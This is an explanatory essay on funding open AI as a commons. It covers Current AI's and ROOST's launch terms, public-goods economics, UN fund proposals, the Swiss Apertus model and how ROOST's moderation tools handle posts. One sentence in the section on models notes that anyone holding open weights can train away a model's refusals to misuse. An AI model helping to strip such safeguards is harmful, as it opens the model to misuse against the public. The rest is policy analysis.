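# Should international coalitions fund public-interest open AI datasets, models and safety tools as commons?

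## What the Paris summit launched and what an AI commons is

An AI commons is a shared collection of datasets, trained models, software and other material for building and running artificial intelligence. Anyone may use it, and its users or contributors help govern it. The idea draws on older internet projects such as Wikipedia and Linux, a free operating system that volunteers and companies maintain. Most of what goes into the leading AI systems is privately owned, and some governments, foundations and companies have proposed jointly funding an open alternative.

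A prominent attempt to fund open AI as a commons began at the AI Action Summit, which France hosted and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the copy of the summit statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Two new organisations launched there. Current AI was set up to give grants for open AI "in the public interest", meaning AI that serves society rather than profit, though people disagree about who decides what counts. ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, was set up to maintain free software that helps online platforms detect, review and report harmful content. Its name refers to the safety of people on platforms, not the alignment of AI models. Whether international coalitions should fund open AI and safety tools depends partly on what kind of goods they are.

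### Public goods, free riders and commons

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to keep people from using it. A lighthouse is the textbook example. A dataset on an open website also fits, because copying it costs almost nothing and the thousandth user takes nothing away from the first.

Suppose that commercial speech recognition works badly for the languages of ten countries, and that a good dataset of recorded and transcribed speech would cost $10 million. Each country would gain $2 million from the dataset, so none would build it alone. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $1 million and end up $1 million better off.

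Each government does better by not paying if the other nine go ahead without it. The nine would pay about $1.1 million each, and the tenth would get its $2 million benefit for free, twice what it would have netted by paying. This is free riding, and if every government reasons the same way, the dataset never gets built, although all ten wanted it. A coalition can survive some free riding, however, since five paying countries break even and six come out slightly ahead. Firm funding from a few countries therefore matters more than expressions of support from many.

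A company might also build the dataset and sell licences to each country at, say, $1.5 million, which would more than cover its costs. Owners can easily restrict access to digital goods, so a dataset is a public good only as long as its owner leaves it open. Restricting it hurts those who are priced out, such as an eleventh country that would gain only $500,000 from the dataset, even though serving that country would cost almost nothing. The argument for public money is therefore strongest where users are too poor or too scattered to attract a seller, and weaker where a company would release the resource anyway.

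The term "public good" describes how people can use a resource, while "commons" describes how they look after it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems whose users had kept them from ruin by making and enforcing their own rules. Software and data decay through neglect rather than overuse, as errors accumulate, code stops working with newer systems, and the people who understood it leave. A speech dataset that a ministry puts online and forgets is a public good but hardly a commons, because nobody maintains it and nobody outside the ministry has a say in it.

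The founders in Paris used the language of both public goods and commons. In *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025), ten governments promised "open public goods and infrastructure", as well as a deliberation process open to civil society and affected communities. In *Launching ROOST*, Camille François described the organisation as "a shared commons of open source safety tooling".

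### Models, datasets and safety tools

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the training process adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called an open-weights model, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and adapt it. But they still cannot see the training data, rebuild the model, or check whether the data included private records. A fully open model also comes with its training code and the training data, or at least a full account of the data.

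The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records that French deputies heard this distinction at a hearing five days before the summit. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, declined to call the Chinese company DeepSeek's model purely open source because the company had not published all of its data. The governments behind the Paris charter had a related worry, writing that openness in AI rested largely on a few actors' decisions to partly open their models. This matters for a commons because outsiders can adapt an open-weights model, but only its developer has the data to retrain it.

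Models are also the expensive item. At the same hearing Benoît Tabaka, head of public policy at Google France, said that a company developing AI models had to raise tens or even hundreds of millions of euros, notably for computing power. The deputy Sophia Chikirou asked what had become of Bloom, an open model that she said had involved about a thousand researchers with the support of France's national research centre. She had heard nothing of it since 2023, and the committee's chair wondered whether it still existed. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, replied that it was still available on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Free access had kept Bloom available, but models date quickly, and retraining one to keep it competitive means paying much of the cost again. Anyone who holds the weights can also try to train away a model's refusals to misuse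 it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Datasets usually cost less than large models, although collecting speech or medical records with proper consent is slow work. They also need continual corrections, additions and deletions. The main danger is to the people in the data, since health records can identify patients and a voice recording can help someone imitate the speaker. The charter's governments accordingly wrote of "structured access" to datasets. The French foreign ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères, 2025) likewise describes sharing health, education and science data under control. Such controls are sensible, but once a gatekeeper decides who may use a dataset, it is no longer a public good in the strict sense defined above. The commons then depends mostly on its rules for who controls access and who appoints them.

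Safety tools don't need giant computing clusters, and most don't need large stores of personal data. They do need constant maintenance, because abusers change their methods. Publishing the code also lets abusers read it. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025) recalls that people had the same fear about open cybersecurity software in the 1990s, but that in practice public scrutiny of the code mostly made systems safer. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because a patch closes a particular hole in a program, while a spammer with a copy of a filter can keep testing messages against it until one gets through.

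### The executives' letter

On 9 February, the day before the summit opened, technology executives and investors published an open letter calling for "new global public goods in AI". The signatories included Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn; Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral; Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart and sat on OpenAI's board. Jeremy Kahn (2025), in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter*, counted ten initial signatories, while Current AI listed eleven.

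In a letter to governments, companies and civil society groups, they mainly asked for "high-value data sets" that the public could use without endangering anyone's privacy. They wrote that researchers would use the datasets against diseases such as cancer and that start-ups would thrive on them. They also wanted incentives for smaller open models that use less energy, open-source AI that is more transparent and safer, and more research into how AI affects schools, hospitals and care at home. Kahn noted that the letter did not specify what the datasets would contain, though it implied that some would be biological or medical.

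The signatories had an interest in the request. Mistral builds models and Hugging Face distributes them, so both stood to benefit from free data that others paid for. That does not make the request wrong, because public goods are supposed to benefit companies along with everybody else. An executive who asks for a dataset that competitors may also use is asking for less than a subsidy for their own company.

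### Current AI's launch terms

Current AI followed on 11 February. In *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), Current AI announced a $400 million investment from the French government, the AI Collaborative, "other leading governments", foundations and companies. The AI Collaborative is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. The other core partners were Google, the software company Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. Hugging Face, Instacart and the Japanese company Sakana AI were listed further down as "supporters". In *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, Kahn (2025) took this as a sign that they had committed less money.

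In the PR Newswire version of the release, Current AI added a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The opening sum was 16 per cent of that target and was promised rather than paid out, and the release set no timetable for payment.

Current AI gave itself three areas of work:

- data, meaning wider access to valuable and locally relevant datasets in fields such as health, education and the media;
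- openness, meaning common standards and tools that keep AI accessible and adaptable;
- accountability, meaning transparency, auditing and public engagement.

Current AI put data first because, its founder Martin Tisné told Kahn, the bottleneck for public goods in AI was data rather than computing power. Much of the data researchers would need is not on the internet, and governments hold a good part of it in forms the public cannot easily access. Tisné also hoped to fund small models for particular uses, which need less energy and are easier for developers to check for bias. At the same time, he ran the AI Collaborative, one of the main donors, and served as France's envoy for public-interest AI at the summit.

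Ten governments endorsed Current AI's charter: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Some other sources give different counts. Current AI's own release lists nine "country partners", omitting India, while its text mentions eight governments, presumably excluding France. The PR Newswire version gives ten. A footnote to the summit statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, lists nine, including India but not Switzerland. Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) reported eleven and named Slovakia, probably in mistake for Slovenia. Ten is the right figure for political endorsement, because the charter names the endorsers and the French foreign ministry also counted ten signatories.

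Ten other governments endorsed Current AI, but only France had visibly agreed to pay for it at launch. France is the only government among the core partners and the only one that the release names as an investor. Gulf News' *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* reported that Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria would also contribute, but the charter contains no sums, and its signatories undertook only to identify their contributions by 30 June 2025.

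France's share is uncertain, because Current AI's release does not break down the funding by donor and the foreign ministry's paper gives only the total. Current AI put that total at $400 million, but Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, told deputies in March 2025 that the foundation had an initial €400 million, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). The difference is small, since the euro was worth about $1.03 at the time of the launch.

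### ROOST's launch terms

ROOST had launched a day earlier, on 10 February, with a much smaller budget and a narrower task. Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit* (2025) reported that it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years, which is a little under $7 million a year. François gives the total as $28 million. The project was developed at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics in New York.

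ROOST's founders wanted to stop companies from building the same safety software over and over. Platformer reports that in 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned other companies' platforms for spam, harassment and abuse, and cut off its customers half an hour after announcing the deal. One customer, the chat service Discord, had to write its own tools from scratch, although Snap, Reddit and others had already built much the same tools internally. Juliet Shen, ROOST's first head of product, had heard similar complaints from engineers across the industry.

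ROOST put child safety first, planning tools to identify, remove and report child sexual abuse material. It also planned classifiers (programs that sort content into harmful and harmless) for text, images and sound. Roblox, the games platform, had already contributed a classifier that detects abuse, racism and sexual content in audio clips. Other tools would give human moderators a console for reviewing posts, with features to reduce the mental strain of the work. Each platform would continue to set its own content rules.

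The partners agreed to use ROOST's tools and to contribute code back, which makes ROOST look more like a commons than a charity that gives software away. This also partly addresses free riding, since everyone can use the fixes a company makes for its own purposes. The agreement binds only those who join, and Platformer noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap had not joined.

ROOST (2025) named nine founding partners, none of them a government. Four were companies (Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox), four were philanthropic or nonprofit bodies (the AI Collaborative, the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Project Liberty Institute), and one was a private donor, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. President Macron's team counted ROOST among the summit's main results, but the money came from private sources. Three of them (Google, the AI Collaborative and the McGovern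 foundation) were also core partners of Current AI.

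## The case for funding open AI internationally

Free riding explains why governments might do better to pay for open AI together, but not what they should buy. Supporters of joint funding want different things, from health datasets to a free chatbot to basic computing for countries that have almost none. They also disagree about who should pay.

### Tisné's case for pooled money and open data

Martin Tisné saw Current AI mainly as a way to give scattered public spending a direction. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, he describes a financial vehicle "to provide a North Star for public financing of critical efforts", with healthcare as an example. A joint fund can require a single format for scans, whereas ten health ministries that each pay for a small collection may end up with ten incompatible formats.

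Governments would supply data as well as money. Tisné told Kahn that governments can sometimes create valuable datasets that the private sector cannot. A national health service, for example, can link a patient's scans to the patient's health ten years later, which no start-up can do from outside.

He also wanted to avoid dependence on a few firms. He said the market "could go either way", towards a handful of companies with proprietary models or towards wide access to open ones, so countries other than the United States and China were "more in the same boat" than they thought. President Macron stated the French interest more directly in Current AI's launch release, saying he expected the partnership to help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". These aims only partly overlap. An open collection of Hausa speech would help Nigerian clinics far more than French start-ups, and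 a fund with one large government donor may face pressure to favour the start-ups.

The donors in this model are volunteers. France gave €100 million, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*.

### Bdeir's free alternative

Ayah Bdeir, who had led AI strategy at Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, became Current AI's chief executive in January 2026. Her aim is broader than Tisné's. She wants an open version of every layer of AI, from hardware to models to applications. She told TechCrunch that the result should be "like the World Wide Web, available to anyone, for free".

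In Graham's *Open Source Is Mischief*, an edited podcast transcript, Bdeir argues that technology now governs so much of life that people outside Silicon Valley need to help design it. AI grew out of decades of open-source work, and she thinks companies are wrong to take those gains and close them off. She also argues that AI systems make mistakes, including in policing and war, and outsiders cannot examine a closed system to find out why.

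She does not expect these arguments to raise much money by themselves. "You have to sell the medicine with the sugar," she says, and for governments the sugar is resilience and sovereignty. Many of them fear that a political decision in Washington could disrupt the American technology they rely on. A government that keeps a copy of an open model on its own servers can go on using it whatever happens abroad. But a government that wants sovereignty may prefer to spend the money at home, on a model that its own engineers know how to rebuild.

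The comparison with the web also has a weakness. CERN, the European particle-physics centre, gave away the web's basic software in 1993, and millions of people then paid for their own servers. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that AI models, unlike ordinary software, need substantial computing, further training and oversight before anyone can use them, and that only a few organisations can currently provide these. It therefore calls for public infrastructure to run open models.

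Unlike open weights, computer time is not a public good, because a chip answering one person's question cannot answer another's at the same time. Suppose a free chatbot costs ten cents per user per month to run. Ten million users would cost $12 million a year, and the bill would grow with every new user. The funder would have to keep paying for the service or ration its use.

Running AI on the user's own device avoids much of this cost. Current AI worked with the Indian government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Others can build on its open design, and people who buy the device pay for the hardware and electricity.

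### Mozilla and the public option

The phrase "public option" comes from American debates about health insurance, where it meant a government plan that competed with private ones. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) argued for an AI public option that would counterbalance corporate AI, not replace it. He reasoned that AI steered by technology billionaires would tend to reflect their interests.

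The Public AI Network, a group of researchers and advocates, developed the idea in Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper*. The paper defines public AI by public access, public accountability and permanence, so that a company cannot open a resource one year and close it the next. It compares AI to highways, libraries and the BBC. Permanence is the most demanding condition because it rules out most grants, which end after a few years.

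Mozilla published its own paper on public AI in September 2024. Tech Brew's *Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI* describes public alternatives at every level, from data and computing to applications and tools for holding AI to account. One example was an American pilot programme in which companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia helped give researchers data and computing power. Nik Marda, who worked on AI governance at Mozilla, wanted "a meaningful public counterpoint to the private AI ecosystem". Mozilla asked lawmakers to fund open infrastructure and research, enforce antitrust law, offer financial incentives for public AI and protect workers. A fund like Current AI can deliver only the funding for open infrastructure and research.

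*Public AI* (2025), from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, adds that every initiative should serve a clearly defined public purpose. The foundation's reframe Tech project states the much more ambitious goal of having at least one fully open model with capabilities comparable to the best proprietary systems. Such a model would cost far more than a dataset, and the cost would recur with each new generation of commercial models.

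Not all advocates of a public option want an international coalition. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) proposes that American federal or state governments develop and operate models themselves. It opposes paying for public benefits through government shareholdings in AI companies, arguing that Norway's dependence on its oil companies has held back its climate policy. It would instead use taxes to share the wealth and a separate public option to shape the technology.

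In June, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, called for an open-source coalition of "middle powers", countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan that are influential but not superpowers (Surman, 2026, *Mozilla President*). He noted that the US government had recently suspended access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and that this had unnerved governments and companies elsewhere. Canada's new AI strategy prioritised open-source technology, the EU had promised to support open alternatives and favour them in procurement, and Britain had announced an Open Source Builder's Fund.

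Surman cited research that values open-source software at $8.8 trillion and estimates that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. These figures show how much people gain from sharing code, but they cover ordinary software, which is much cheaper to copy and run than a large model. He also cited a study in which open models' share of use rose from 1 or 2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent by mid-2025. The data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, so they do not cover AI use as a whole. Chinese companies' models accounted for much of the growth, which is a problem for anyone seeking an alternative to both American and Chinese laboratories.

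Surman did not propose a joint fund or a specific sum. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate group of more than 50 organisations, also lists an open stack and cooperation among middle powers among its areas of work. However, its members are mostly nonprofits and research groups without a treasury to draw on.

### The United Nations and a global fund

UN officials' case for funding starts with the countries that have the least. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, proposed a global fund. According to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, the fund would collect public and private donations and "put a floor under the AI divide". Later in September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options". The UN's *Objective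 5.9* now marks that request as completed.

In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to move a group of countries from "AI nascent" to "AI experimenters" over two to four years. Nascent countries have unreliable internet and electricity, few structured datasets and hardly any experts. Experimenters have some computing in universities or ministries and are trying out AI in fields such as health and farming. The fund would pay for a minimum of skills, computing, data and models, and help each government write a national strategy.

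The sum is small for the task. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the fund covered all of them, each would get $11 million to $33 million.

Guterres expected governments and philanthropies to provide most of the money. He also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. Unitaid, a global health agency, has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 through a charge on airline tickets. That charge is compulsory where a government imposes it, while platforms could stop donating at any time.

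The plan would give recipients more say than Current AI's published launch terms do. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the beneficiaries would sit on the steering committee. Independent experts would assess proposals, and a wider advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a voice. The plan also calls for public reporting of contributions and decisions.

An African summit in early 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, and the EU launched €200 billion of AI investment, but Guterres warned that several recent announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. His own fund has since had the same problem. In February 2026 he set its target at $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*, he calls this less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual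 revenue.

By July Guterres was promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). More than 20 countries had by then nominated centres for a related training and exchange network, but nominating a centre costs them much less than pledging cash. In late November allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as Guterres's proposal and named no donor. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the money.

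More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration from the February summit in New Delhi. It took note of a Global AI Impact Commons, for spreading successful uses of AI from one region to another, and a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. A Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promoted access to basic AI resources. All three are voluntary, and the declaration gave them no budget. A catalogue of successful projects is useful to a ministry that already has engineers and computers, but it does little for the countries that Guterres calls nascent.

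### A CERN for AI

CAIRNE, a network of European AI researchers, has long campaigned for a public AI centre modelled on CERN, where member states jointly pay for machines that none would build alone. The most detailed plan for such a centre comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, which in 2024 put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. Member countries would govern the laboratory, with room for trusted partners outside the EU. It would publish much of its work but restrict access to results with dangerous uses.

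The EU has funded much smaller projects. OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, brings together 20 universities, companies and computing centres to build fully open language models for Europe's languages. Its budget is €37.4 million over three years, of which the EU provides €20.6 million. RAISE, short for Resource for AI Science in Europe, began as a €107 million pilot in November 2025. It pools computing, data and expertise for scientists who use or study AI, but building a shared general-purpose model is not its main purpose. The two budgets total about €144 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the think tank's lower estimate.

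Politicians have found it easier to promise shared computing power than shared models. The European Commission, for example, has compared to CERN its €20 billion plan for "gigafactories", huge computing centres that it would develop with private companies. These would give European developers more capacity, but a company that trained a model there would not have to give it away.

### Apertus

The best example of a fully open public model, Apertus, came from one country, Switzerland. EPFL and ETH Zurich, the country's two federal technology institutes, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* quotes Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, describing the aim as an open model, "including data, training pipeline, and methodology", that anyone can build on without permission.

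Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from more than 1,000 languages. About 40 per cent of the text was not in English. The developers left out pages from websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect them, even if the pages had been gathered before the owners refused. Outsiders can check this because the training data are open.

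Training the larger version took roughly 6 million processor-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer, using as many as 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips at once. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the computing would cost about $12 million, excluding salaries, experiments and failed runs. Switzerland could afford this alone, so it went ahead even though other countries could benefit without paying.

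In the team's own tests of general language understanding, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5 per cent. Meta's Llama 3.1, at the same size, scored 67.3, and a slightly larger model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 69.8. This was a good result for a public team with fully documented data. But the other two models dated from 2024, and the tests did not focus on advanced mathematics or programming, where commercial models have since improved a great deal. Apertus is useful where people need to know what went into a model or want to adapt it to a neglected language. It does not meet the reframe Tech project's goal of matching the best proprietary systems.

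Current AI nevertheless chose Apertus for its experimental chatbot, Alpha Chat, after an evaluation of the available models' data origins, openness, governance and command of languages. It would probably have chosen a different model if it had considered only capability.

### Where markets fall short

All these proposals assume that companies will supply too little open AI. The best evidence comes from languages whose speakers have little money. A UN scientific panel found in November 2026 that AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles. One reason, according to Guterres's financing report, is that returns in the least prepared countries are often too low to attract enough private investment.

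Companies do serve some small languages, though badly. Bdeir objects that large companies build multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context", and mentions missionaries' Bible translations that became training data before Indigenous communities had agreed. Companies have no commercial reason to record everyday speech in a village, ask permission properly and share the result with competitors. A public model does not by itself provide such recordings either. Apertus was trained on more than 1,000 languages, but a language with little text online can add only a little training data, whoever pays for the computing. This supports Tisné's view that data should come first.

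Markets also fund upkeep poorly, and donors are not much better at it. A company has little reason to correct a free dataset that its rivals also use, and a minister gets more attention for launching a project than for fixing one. Guterres's report says that AI skills need constant updating and "ongoing investment", yet it also suggests a time-limited fund with an exit strategy. The Public AI Network insists on permanence, which is more realistic but requires governments to commit money for much longer than they usually do.

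The case is weaker for general-purpose models, because companies already give away the weights of capable ones to win market share. A publicly funded model would mainly add open training data and a developer that answers to the public. Auditors and researchers need both, but a handful of such models may be enough, and Switzerland has shown that one rich country can produce one. Matching the best commercial systems would require tens of billions, which only a coalition could raise. But at that scale, even the proponents of a CERN for AI want to keep some of the results closed.

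## Are the initiatives too small or symbolic?

Most researchers who doubted Current AI at its launch liked the idea of public funding for open AI but questioned whether so little money, some of it from Google and Salesforce, could change who controls the technology.

### The critics' case

In the run-up to the summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French data centres and AI projects, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. That is about 280 times the $400 million (about €390 million) promised to Current AI, the public alternative, and it covers France alone. If Current AI hopes to rival commercial AI, its funding is far too small. The gap matters much less for a speech dataset, which costs a few million dollars whatever investors spend on data centres.

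Other critics worried about where the money came from. Andrew Strait, then associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, expected Current AI's funders to pull it in conflicting directions. He said the challenge would be who sat on its board and steering committee. Gaia Marcus, the institute's director, wanted a wide range of donors and full openness about spending. She also warned of "public interest washing", since almost any project can claim to serve the public. Nyalleng Moorosi of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wanted a proper definition of "public interest", so that companies could not supply their own.

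Abeba Birhane, who runs the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Lab, raised the deeper objection that many public-interest projects amount to giving people more AI, or giving corporate models better data. This criticism applies to open datasets. Google can use a free collection of Hausa speech on the same terms as a Nigerian clinic, and has far more computing power to do so. Hausa speakers would still get better speech recognition, though possibly from Google.

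In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, the co-directors of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, supported the French effort but feared it would fail unless governments also confronted a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". They wrote that a handful of firms control both the infrastructure and the routes to customers. In *Nature* in 2024, Myers West, David Gray Widder and Meredith Whittaker had argued that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend AI systems but does not by itself disperse power. Moorosi gave the example of a public project that rents a private company's cloud under a contract that leaves it unclear who owns the public's data.

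Tisné's view that data is the real bottleneck is plausible for a Hausa speech recogniser but much less so for a free chatbot with millions of users. But in a statement that Kahn quotes, Macron promised that Current AI would give its partners access to computing power as well as data. Either way, a grant-making fund cannot break up a concentrated market. Kak and Myers West's argument gives governments a good reason to enforce competition law too, but little reason not to pay for datasets.

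Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, was more enthusiastic. He told Computer Weekly that he had attended many government events that ended in handshakes and warm words, and that the ones that mattered had produced "institutions, money, change and delivery".

### Current AI after the launch

By Bracken's standard, Current AI had a slow start. In the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*, foundation president John Palfrey called for acting "swiftly and effectively". Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee on 13 May and advertised for its first chief executive in July. Bdeir started in January 2026, eleven months after the launch, and the first grants followed in June.

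Fundraising also seems to have stalled. Current AI put its backing at "over $400 million" in July 2025, and The Next Web reported about the same figure a year later. To reach its target of $2.5 billion over five years, Current AI would have to raise about $2.1 billion more by early 2030.

Tisné now chairs the board, according to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank. He still runs the AI Collaborative, one of the main donors, so a donor's chief executive leads the body that oversees how Current AI spends donors' money. This is not the corporate capture that Strait feared, since the AI Collaborative is a philanthropy. Bdeir stresses that the backers expect no financial return: "They're not investors, they're funders." But a funder can influence an organisation without earning anything from it, for instance if staff avoid projects that might annoy Google.

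In Graham's podcast transcript, Bdeir sums up her strategy as "fund, build, bridge". Current AI gives grants, assembles an open set of AI components with partners, and connects the people working on them so that separate projects become a movement. She describes the organisation as a technology company, a philanthropy and a government body all at once, and admits this makes it complicated to run.

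The first grants totalled $3.2 million, an average of $800,000 for each of four organisations working in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. One project is collecting datasets for more than 50 African languages. Another is making offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory in the Amazon. The grants also fund tools to audit AI systems. Bdeir conceded that none of the grantees had fully worked out who should own the data.

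These projects match Current AI's original priorities well, but sixteen months after the launch, its $3.2 million in grants amounted to 0.8 per cent of the $400 million pledged. That is about a quarter of the estimated computing cost of Apertus, the Swiss model. Total spending must be higher, because the grant figure leaves out salaries and whatever Current AI has spent on its own products.

Current AI also has a grant programme for preserving cultures, which grew out of a dinner invitation. Bdeir had asked an image generator for a picture of an iftar, the meal that ends a day's fast in Ramadan. The picture showed orange hummus, tiny portions and no water. She blames training images that reflect Western ideas of the Arab world. Better data might fix this, and collecting it does not require a large computing cluster.

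Current AI began a twelve-month project called AI Potluck, in which each partner contributes a component. Its first product was Alpha Chat, the experimental chatbot that runs on Apertus. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks and launched it in Geneva in July 2026. According to EPFL, the chatbot does not present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. Users can see how much time and energy they have used and which tools the system calls on, and they can delete all their data with one click.

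Alpha Chat shows that open components can work together, and it has some features that a commercial company might not choose to build. Ten organisations built it in seven weeks, which is impressively quick. But the partners supplied the computing power, the model and the safety tools, so the chatbot depends on their generosity to keep running. It therefore does little to address AI Now's point about infrastructure. Suno Sutra, the offline device for 22 Indian languages, addresses it better because its users don't need the cloud. But it will help farmers only if someone mass-produces it at a price they can afford.

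Current AI has also agreed with Sakana AI, one of its launch supporters, to develop shared open components for Japanese and for communities in poorer countries that the big models serve poorly. Companies are eager to serve the wealthy Japanese market, so the case for charitable money is weaker there than in the Amazon.

### Bdeir's answer on scale

When an interviewer asked whether $3.2 million could make much difference, Bdeir replied, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm."

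Much of what the grants pay for is useful even at a small scale. A few hundred thousand dollars can pay speakers of a small language to record and transcribe their speech, and the recordings are valuable even if nobody else uses them. A community that wants to keep its data at home has no interest in scale. Auditing tools are cheap to copy, so one good tool could serve regulators in many countries.

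Her answer does not work for the free "public option" she wants to build, because a chatbot that few people use gives commercial companies no reason to change their behaviour. Current AI also invites people to judge it by its scale when it advertises a $2.5 billion target. It could defend its present work by calling itself a modest fund for neglected languages, but that would mean giving up its larger claim.

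Current AI is not a large grant-maker either. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that the foundation gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits in October 2026, following a fund of the same size the year before. The 2026 round was more than fifteen times as large as Current AI's first one. The money was for community services, the arts and local journalism, not for open AI, and recipients may use any company's tools or none. Still, a foundation tied to a leading AI company now gives far more to community groups than the fund meant to offer an alternative.

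### How ROOST's tools handle a post

ROOST has about $7 million a year, far less than Current AI, but it has more working software. In July, ROOST (2025) announced two main tools, Osprey and Coop. Discord had written Osprey for its own use and donated it. Coop came from a start-up called Cove, whose software ROOST bought with philanthropic money so it could publish the code.

Suppose a new account on a small social network sends the same photograph to 300 strangers in ten minutes. The network feeds the account's activity into Osprey as a stream of events, such as sign-ups and messages. Its safety staff have already written rules, perhaps including one that flags any account less than a day old that contacts more than 100 strangers. Osprey checks each event against these rules, which may number in the thousands, and labels the account when one matches. An analyst can then search past events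 for other accounts that behave the same way.

Osprey works mainly on patterns of behaviour, so the photograph needs a separate check. Coop can send it to a free program from Meta that reduces an image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. If there is a match, the post goes into a queue for a human reviewer, who sees the surrounding conversation and the account's history and decides what to do. Coop carries out the decision and records it.

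If the photograph shows child sexual abuse, Coop can also send a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material. US law requires platforms to make these reports, but in 2024 more than 8 per cent of the technology industry's reports contained too little information for the centre to tell where the offence took place, according to ROOST's roadmap. Coop now adds the sender's IP address to its reports automatically.

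Coop and Osprey do not yet work together. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes a future in which reviewers using Coop can see what Osprey has flagged and their decisions improve Osprey's rules. For now, a social network's own engineers would have to connect the two tools.

### Who uses ROOST's tools

The social network Bluesky runs Osprey, and the messaging service Kyodo uses Coop. According to ROOST, Coop caught threats that Kyodo used to miss, and Kyodo's chief executive said it had "totally transformed how we protect people". Another adopter, with tens of millions of users, estimates that it cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95 per cent. ROOST does not name the company or say how much it spent before, and the estimate may leave out the cost of the engineers who now have to run the software. But a large saving is plausible for a company that had been paying for a commercial product.

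ROOST's figures for Osprey's daily workload vary. Shen's *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee*, from late 2025, gives hundreds of millions of events at organisations such as Bluesky. The May 2026 roadmap implies about 100 million, and a later ROOST post gives more than 50 million. Even the lowest figure, which is the safest to use, is nearly 600 events a second. This shows that Osprey can handle a large platform's traffic, but not how much abuse it stops, because most events on a social network are harmless.

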